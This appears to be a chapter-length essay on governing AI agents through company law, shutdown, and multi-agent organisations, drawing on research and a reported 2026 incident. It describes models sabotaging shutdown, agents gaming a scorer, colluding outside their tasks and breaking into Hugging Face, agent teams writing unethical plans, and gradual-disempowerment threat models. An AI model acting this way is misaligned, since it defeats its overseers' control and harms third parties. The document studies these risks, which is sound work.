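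The register would solve the problem of thin identity, because every signed action would be traceable to a named owner. Courts would not have to count the AI systems inside the A-corp, because none of them would legally exist. The A-corp also could not escape liability by blaming a rogue subordinate.

The proposed solution to thick identity relies on the resource constraint thesis, which is that an AI agent needs money, and above all the computing power to run, whatever it is trying to achieve. If its resources belong to an A-corp, a court can take them. An AI manager trying to keep a warehouse stocked will therefore avoid damages claims even if it cares nothing for the law. It will also share its key only with systems whose goals match its own, since any other system might spend the money on something else.

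Managers will make mistakes, but an A-corp whose managers work against each other will tend to run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals, without anyone having to work out which AI systems share which goals. They compare this selection with how firms choose their founders, promote trusted employees and go bankrupt.

This would give an AI agent something to lose, which is the main thing earlier proposals to govern agents through incentives lacked. But the deterrence condition still applies, so an A-corp with £5 million would have no more reason than any other firm to forgo the £10 million crime. Market selection wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose 300 such A-corps commit the crime and courts catch a third of them. One hundred lose everything and 200 end up with £15 million each, so the group's average wealth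 doubles from £5 million to £10 million. Selection removes A-corps that lose money, but at this rate of detection, breaking the law is profitable on average. The proposal therefore needs capital requirements or compulsory insurance. Arbel and colleagues mention that courts could pursue the owners of A-corps with too little capital.

The threat also works only on an agent whose goals extend into the future. If an agent's goal is to finish a task this afternoon, losing its assets next year won't affect that goal. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who dislikes how an A-corp spends its money can take the money out, and court penalties would do little to deter an A-corp with no money. They suggest that owners might let AI managers spend some of the assets on the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. This would strengthen the incentive to obey the law, but it would also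 give AI systems independent wealth.

### Objections to companies run by algorithms

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned against putting algorithms in control of companies. He argued that company law in many countries already made this possible, and that such companies would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish helps most. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Companies can also move between jurisdictions, which compete for their fees, so no single government could easily stop the practice.

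Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They argue that AI agents will do business anyway, so it is better if they do it in a form that courts can see. They accept that voluntary registration would fail, because a pedestrian can't choose which company's vehicle hits her, some agents will lie about who they are, and a money launderer prefers partners who don't ask questions. They would therefore require agents that do significant business to register, and require businesses to check for registration. They think a large country could enforce this by denying unregistered agents access to its markets and to computing power.

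The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments can control those points of access. If they can, an unregistered agent will struggle to buy anything. Without that control, only agents willing to obey the law will become A-corps, and the criminals LoPucki describes will operate elsewhere.

Another objection is that the scheme treats AI as if it were human. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that accountability presupposes a self that persists through time and carries its past with it, which they say people have and AI agents lack. In their view, an agent's record is evidence of its reliability under familiar conditions but not of its character. Arbel and colleagues reply that their proposal requires only a system that changes its behaviour when costs change, not one with an inner self, fear or desire. Their online simulation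 lets readers watch language models change their behaviour in this way.

Their reply is sufficient for fines, which work on any system that predicts a loss and avoids it, although behaviour in a simulation is modest evidence of behaviour in business. The reply is weaker for reputation, because an A-corp could replace its model overnight and keep its name. Ten years of good conduct would then be weak evidence of how it would behave the next day. An ordinary company can replace its staff too, but rarely all at once.

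A more serious worry, familiar from Christiano's essay, is that an AI system might behave well only while that serves it, and an A-corp would help it grow rich in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that visible wealth is easier to confiscate than hidden wealth, that an agent doing well within the law has less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would want to defend the order they profit from. A related fear is that A-corps would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that people would still have votes and could tax the A-corps or limit their size.

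These answers hold as long as the state can collect the tax and seize the property. The defence by other A-corps also works only if they don't all fail together, which is doubtful if many run the same model. Arbel and colleagues name two further problems, criminals who switch identities and a single act that causes a catastrophe, but don't answer either. The second is especially hard for any system of penalties, because an agent that gets everything it wants from one act has no further use for the assets a court would take.

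### Agents designed to obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) instead propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings, such as government. The agent would serve its principal loyally, but only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes for its principal whenever it could get away with them. The law would impose duties on agents directly, and could do so without giving them rights.

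An A-corp obeys the law to avoid penalties, so its obedience depends on the chance of detection. A truly law-following agent would obey even if detection were impossible. It would also refuse unlawful instructions, as a clerk could before software took over the job. This standard is more modest than List's, because philosophers disagree about what morality requires, whereas laws are written down and courts settle disputes about them. Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code, but current language models can read the law as written.

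However, getting an AI to read a law is easier than giving it the disposition to obey, and no developer can yet guarantee that disposition. In the British government's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had no permission to touch. Even an AI that obeys the law may do harm if the law is bad, and a government that can change the law can legalise the orders it wants to give.

Blycha and colleagues propose adding an external check by registering each AI system as a legal object that belongs to an identified person or company. The object would have machine-readable terms, and software would test every action against them before allowing it. Unlike an A-corp, the AI system would not own anything or be a party to anything. They are promoting their own design, and they list testing it in practice among the remaining work.

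### The East India Company

All these proposals assume that the state is stronger than whatever it restrains. The history of the East India Company casts doubt on that assumption. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for a century and a half it was mainly a business, with shareholders and a board of directors in London. After its troops won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, it ruled tens of millions of people. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 men, by a common estimate twice the size of Britain's own.

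Parliament took control of the Company in steps:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and revenue in India |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control through which ministers could direct the Company's political and military affairs |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
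| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether and left it to govern India under supervision |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories, powers and army to the Crown |

Britain could control the Company because the Company needed things that only Britain could supply. When it ran out of money in 1772 and asked the government for a loan, Parliament attached conditions. Its charter also expired periodically, every twenty years from 1793, so the directors had to keep asking for renewal. The directors and the head office were in London, within reach of British courts. Most of the men who ran the Company's affairs in India hoped to retire to Britain with their fortunes, which they could not have done as rebels. Parliament could also put them on trial, as it did Governor-General Warren Hastings, though his trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal.

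Control came slowly partly because a letter took about six months to reach India by sea, so London usually learnt of events too late to change them. Britain also profited from the Company, which paid the government £400,000 a year from 1767, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. In 1783 the House of Lords rejected a bill that would have gone further than the 1784 Act, after the Company and the king had opposed it. The state also had no administration ready to replace the Company's. It took the first step only after the Company nearly went bankrupt, and the last only after the great rebellion of 1857. Meanwhile the Company had kept collecting taxes in Bengal through the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates as many as ten million.

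The case partly supports the resource constraint thesis, because Parliament first gained real leverage over the Company when it needed cash. Governments would have similar leverage over an AI system that depends on data centres and electricity. It would also be easy to give AI systems permissions that lapse unless renewed. But AI agents have no equivalent of the Company officers who hoped to retire to English country houses, and an agent that could earn its own money and secure its own computing power would not need to ask for a loan.

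The other difference is time. Parliament needed 85 years to bring the Company under state control, and it had them because the Company acted no faster than Parliament did. State control also did not align the Company with the people it ruled, because it made the Company answer to Parliament, in which Indians had no vote.

### Dissolving a firm and shutting down an AI system

The East India Company formally ceased to exist in 1874. By then, its soldiers, clerks and tax collectors had been working for the Crown for years. Dissolution ends a company's power to own property and act in its own name, but it leaves the company's people alive and free to work elsewhere.

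Dissolving an organisation destroys the arrangement between its people, which is very hard to rebuild. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave up its licences to audit public companies in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice. Its clients left, and its staff of about 85,000 people worldwide found other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then there was no firm left to benefit.

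An AI system differs on both counts. Stopping it is easy to undo, because anyone who has the file of numbers that make up the model can restart it exactly as it was. Stopping it completely can be very hard, because it requires finding every copy. If there were 100 copies and investigators had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of finding them all. Nobody can recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

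Arbel and colleagues reply that a stored copy is like DNA in a test tube, and does nothing until somebody supplies the computing power to run it. Sellers of computing power would rather deal with a registered A-corp they can sue than with an anonymous agent with no bank account. Arbel and colleagues therefore suggest treating the agent as existing for as long as its A-corp does. A company that stops one copy of the model has not legally shut down the agent if the A-corp keeps its property and contracts. The agent ends if a court dissolves the A-corp, even if copies of the model remain on a disk.

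An advantage of this definition is that anybody can check whether an A-corp still exists. Dissolving an A-corp removes the agent's property and authority in one step, as dissolving a firm does. It doesn't remove the ability, which in a firm depends on people working together and in an AI system is stored in the model file. A new owner could register another A-corp the next day and run the same model, with the same faults. The protection therefore depends on the scarcity of computing power, which may become less scarce. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

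An AI system might also resist being stopped, and what it regards as ceasing to exist matters here. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted did so more often. Changing a few words of the instruction also made o3 resist less, so the results are weak evidence of any fixed wish to survive.

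If models do resist shutdown less when a copy will remain, a developer may be able to switch them off more easily by promising to keep one. Anthropic has made such a promise about its models, partly for this reason. But a stored copy also makes a shutdown reversible, so a state that wanted to permanently eliminate a dangerous system would have to insist on deleting the copy.

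## What happens when AI agents replace the people in an organisation

Courts, boards and auditors control a company mostly through the people in it, who fear prison, listen to arguments and give evidence. Companies are now handing some of those people's work to AI agents, and a few researchers have built small firms staffed only by AI agents. These firms are crude, but unlike with ordinary companies, researchers can run them dozens of times and compare each with a single agent doing the same job.

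### A consultancy staffed by copies of one model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with agents working alone on the same 12 tasks. The team and the lone agent ran on the same model. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, call a team an AI organisation when its agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal.

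In ten of the tasks, an imaginary consultancy had to write a business plan for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on enforcement actions by ten American federal agencies, so the harmful answers involved conduct that regulators had already pursued. One task is based on Wells Fargo's false accounts and another on Volkswagen's emissions software. In the loan task, a bank wants more profit from lending and notes that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who refinance often and pay late fees. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more.

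The consultancy had managers (such as a research director), specialists in subjects such as costs, and interns who each did a single job, such as searching the web. They emailed one another in rounds, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The lone agent also received the list of roles, with an instruction to imagine the staff's discussion before writing.

In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. A project manager split the work into tickets for coding agents, each of which needed another coder's approval for its code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles and attract as many views as possible. The researchers had given false articles more views on average, so a program that maximised only views would recommend falsehoods. The other program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient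 cost eight times as much as sending them home.

Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it on new data and counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases. For the consultancy, seven AI models from different developers marked each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The models based their ethics marks on eight questions adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. A high ethics mark therefore means that a proposal kept to Anthropic's published standard, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

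With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved better business results than lone agents but behaved less ethically. On the consultancy tasks, the lone agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics. Part of this gap arose because lone agents refused more tasks, and a refusal received full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, so refusals explain about 22 per cent of the original difference.

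In one pair of answers to the loan task, the lone agent would not target vulnerable borrowers and instead proposed financial education and clearer fees. Its answer scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. The organisation proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and offering them loans that they would refinance every 18 months. It also advised the bank to prepare a file of justifications for regulators. Its answer scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

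The marking scheme for business required graders to penalise a proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. A principled refusal could hardly score well under that rule, so the scoring itself produces some of the trade-off between ethics and profit. It doesn't produce the gap in ethics, which the graders marked separately.

AI graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check, Shen and colleagues asked paid volunteers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. They told the volunteers to judge what would happen if a company followed the plan, regardless of how politely it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the lone agents' 0.72. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the gap was smaller with human raters but still large. Only one person rated each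 proposal, and none was an expert in ethics.

### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and traced part of the difference to how the work was divided. An agent assigned to project revenue or search the web did not consider how the plan would affect borrowers, because its assignment didn't include that. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, and a single agent working on the whole problem always discussed the ethics.

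In one run of the news task, one agent wrote a document stating that the program should minimise misinformation, while another wrote the ranking code, which gave higher priority to the articles most likely to be false. Neither saw the other's work. False articles made up 88 per cent of the program's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for the matching lone agent, which had written both the document and the code. Both figures exceeded the task's limit of 5 per cent. The team's program attracted 4.1 million views and the lone agent's 2.7 million.

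The other cause was that objections were ignored or never raised. Agents in the consultancy who raised ethical concerns got no answer from colleagues busy with their own assignments, who then stopped including them in emails. Work on the proposal continued without the objectors, which made a refusal less likely. In the software team, one coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second had written a more balanced program, but it deferred to the first and approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

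Adding a reviewer can therefore make things worse if the others become less careful because they expect someone else to check. Shen and colleagues report that adding review alone did not close the gap, though they give no figures and leave better remedies to future work. Agents trained to be helpful also tend to help one another. When one agent suggested something unethical, the others often added a caveat but kept the suggestion.

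Much of this also happens in large human firms. Wells Fargo's regional executives objected to the sales plans for years, but the plans continued, and Volkswagen's engineers objected at meetings that ended with permission to go on. Unlike those employees, the agents had no bonus to earn and no supervisor to fear. In a human firm, it is hard to tell how much misconduct comes from greed and fear and how much from dividing the work so that nobody looks at the whole. Among the agents, dividing the work was apparently enough by itself. That inference is a little uncertain, because language models learn from human writing, and a model told to play a cost analyst may imitate the cost analysts described there.

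An objector at Volkswagen eventually went to the regulators. The agents in the consultancy could write only to the colleagues on their contact lists, so if those colleagues ignored them, they had nobody else to tell. A company could quite cheaply give its agents a way to report concerns to a person, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

### Newer models and other developers

The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

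| Setting | Ethics: lone agent's lead, Opus 4.1 | Ethics: lone agent's lead, Opus 4.5 | Business: organisation's lead, Opus 4.1 | Business: organisation's lead, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

The gap between lone agents and organisations nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. The lone agents had hardly changed, so the improvement came from how the model behaved in a team. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of lone agents and organisations equally, by 0.213, so the organisations remained as far behind as before. Two of the ten consultancy tasks still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

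OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Organisations of GPT-5-mini were often worse at business than the lone agent, because their members failed to send emails or format them correctly. These models were not trained on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues rescored them using a standard based on OpenAI's published rules. A gap then appeared in some tasks, including one of 1.4 points in the loan task, but most tasks still showed no gap. All the models date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

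Changing the organisation chart made little difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, some strictly hierarchical and some with no hierarchy. The consultancy's ethics depended most on how many of the agents had instructions to ignore ethics. For a firm that wants a well-behaved team of agents, the choice of model and instructions therefore seems to matter more than who reports to whom.

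The experiment shows that a developer who tests one agent and finds it well behaved can't assume that a team of them will be. As Shen and colleagues say, it doesn't show that AI organisations behave worse than single agents in general. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that a group may also lack other safety properties that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, and may have a dangerous ability that none of them has.

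### An organisation that nobody planned

Unlike Shen and colleagues' agents, which were given an organisation, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents formed their own in July 2026, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and reasoning.

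To test how well several models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was meant to work alone and break into one program through one specified weakness. The test makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages that they all used. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there. More than 50 others joined in within a few hours, and by 13 July the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

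The agents had different tasks, but they all needed a passing score from an automatic scorer. One agent became the main coordinator after complaining in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point worked on something that began with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, using words such as HOLD and VETO and naming an "owner" for a piece of work, but the rules did not always prevent conflicts.

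Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its help "saves hundreds". Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran, because only a group can lose members to learn something and still continue.

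Information spread just as freely, including a mistaken belief about how the agents would be scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they didn't think they could use it. They turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put that check into effect, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Hundreds of agents were trying to get past a check that apparently did not exist, much as the Post Office pursued money that was not missing.

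Very few agents dissented. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began on 11 July, and found that over 90 per cent soon joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the attack continued without it.

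If each of 700 human conspirators had a 1 per cent chance of telling somebody, independently of the others, the chance of them all keeping the secret would be less than one in a thousand. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If one copy would go along with the attack, nearly all of them would, so adding more copies did little to raise the chance that one would refuse or report it.

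The group had a good claim to be an agent in List's sense, because it kept a shared record of what it took to be true, pursued a goal and changed its plans when they failed. It had no charter, owner or pay. It broke up quickly because many of its members' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

Wijk and colleagues had six days to review over a thousand very long records, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. They warn that Sol may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. Sol was also involved in the attack, though it supplied only about 5 per cent of the agents. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their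 conclusions beyond what they note.

The agents were also working under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and that the research model that drove the attack was for internal use only. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in how to collaborate might have made agents follow one another's requests, but the investigators did not look into it. If that is right, this team formed partly because developers teach agents to collaborate, which they do because customers want agents that work well in teams.

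The human organisation around the agents failed in a more familiar way. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Wells Fargo had such signs for 14 years, but OpenAI had them only for weeks because the agents went from their first message to the attack in three days.

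### How much work AI does in firms

Ordinary companies are a long way from running without people. Shen and colleagues report that software engineering is the most common use of AI agents at work, and they describe growing use of teams of agents in research, data analysis and customer service. But OpenAI estimates that even within the company, agents working without help complete fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours.

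An agent can also write most of a program without deciding what the program should do. Suppose writing code is 40 per cent of the work of a software release, and AI does it four times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the firm can produce only about 43 per cent more releases. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree, and as long as people do those jobs, they can still stop a project.

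### Patel's fully automated firm

In his 2025 essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*, the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines firms staffed entirely by AIs. He argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and too little about the advantages of being digital. A firm could copy its best AI engineer or manager, along with everything it had learnt, or copy a whole team that worked well together.

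An AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs Patel's imagined firm. The real Pichai can't follow what nearly 200,000 employees are doing, so he depends on summaries. The AI version would have enough computing power to look at the work directly. It would send copies of itself to run different parts of the business and then absorb what they had learnt. Ordinary skill would be cheap, because the firm would pay only for the computing power to run each copy. Very long thought about a few large decisions would be expensive, and Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on its chief executive's thinking.

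A firm like this would avoid some of the failures in Shen and colleagues' experiment. If the agent that wrote the ranking code also remembered writing the document about misinformation, it might notice the contradiction. But copies would have to merge what they know, and today's agents mostly send one another text. Adding copies would also bring in a narrower range of ideas than hiring different people.

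Patel's firm might have much lower internal agency costs, since a chief executive has less reason to distrust its own copies. But its owners would face a different risk. Suppose a human firm has 1,000 managers, each with a 2 per cent chance of secretly working against it. The firm should expect about 20 bad managers, and the other 980 may catch them. If it replaces them all with copies of one AI manager that has the same 2 per cent chance of bad goals, the expected number is still 20. But now there is a 98 per cent chance that no managers are bad, which would make the firm more reliable than one run by humans. There is also a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 are bad, which would leave no honest manager to notice or correct the problem.

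Patel also expects automated firms to evolve. A successful company today can't reproduce itself, because its strengths lie in habits and relationships that are hard to copy to new branches. An automated firm could duplicate itself exactly, so whatever made it successful would spread. This process would favour firms that grow and outlast their rivals, but it wouldn't favour firms that are good for people unless people still decide which firms succeed.

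### When firms and states no longer need people's labour

For the past two centuries, people have had some say in how firms and states act because firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of this need. A firm that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ignores its citizens may face strikes, unpaid taxes or an army that will not fire on a crowd. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each firm and each state has a reason to use it, because its rivals will. Institutions then gradually lose one of their reasons to do what people want, even if nobody intends this.

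People could lose influence without becoming poor. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from tax on wages, so a general strike would threaten most of its income. Years later, companies run largely by AI pay £480 billion in tax, and tax on wages brings in only £20 billion. The government can now afford generous benefits, so people may live better than before. But a strike would threaten only 4 per cent of its income, and people would have to rely on the government's goodwill or the next election to keep those benefits.

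Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so people who lose influence over the economy can't count on elections to protect them or on using the state to get that influence back. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI systems that write much of what people read can affect how they vote. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or an AI that is hostile to people. The argument is close to Christiano's first scenario, but puts more weight on existing institutions and less on what training rewards.

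The historical evidence is mixed. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less answerable to their citizens, which fits the argument. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because other people care about them. Needing people's labour also doesn't guarantee that they are treated well. Slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved, and the East India Company kept collecting taxes from Bengal's farmers during a famine. Labour gives people power when they have rights that let them withhold it. This evidence suggests that economic need is one of several things that protect people, and that Kulveit and colleagues' case is strongest where the other protections are weak.

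*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios, including this one, assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption may not hold, because millions of people who were losing their jobs would still have votes and the ability to cause disruption for some years, and they might use both to slow the change. But a country that slowed down might fall behind its rivals, which is why Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as regulation. Their scenario is also most dangerous where people are getting richer, because they have less reason to stop the change.

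Another reply is that people would still own the companies. If AI multiplies profits, shareholders gain, and a state could give every citizen shares. Hanson's answer to Christiano was similar, since he thought the worry was essentially about relative wealth. Ownership gives people a claim that doesn't depend on their work. But many people own little or nothing today, and a share is worth only what courts will enforce, so this reply still depends on who influences the state.

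A third possibility is that well-aligned AI would prevent the problem. If everybody had a faithful AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would make the scenario considerably less likely, which is a good reason to care who gets to use capable AI. But the scenario could still happen, because companies and ministries would have faithful AI too. An agent that serves a company's board perfectly will help the company cut its wage bill and lobby for lower taxes. The result then depends on how much computing power each side can afford, and most citizens could not match Patel's $100 billion.

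Timing matters to all of these replies, because votes, strikes and taxes on wages give people the most influence while firms and governments still need their work. A rule that shares out ownership of automated companies, or requires a person to approve certain decisions, would therefore be easier to pass before AI agents replace workers than afterwards.
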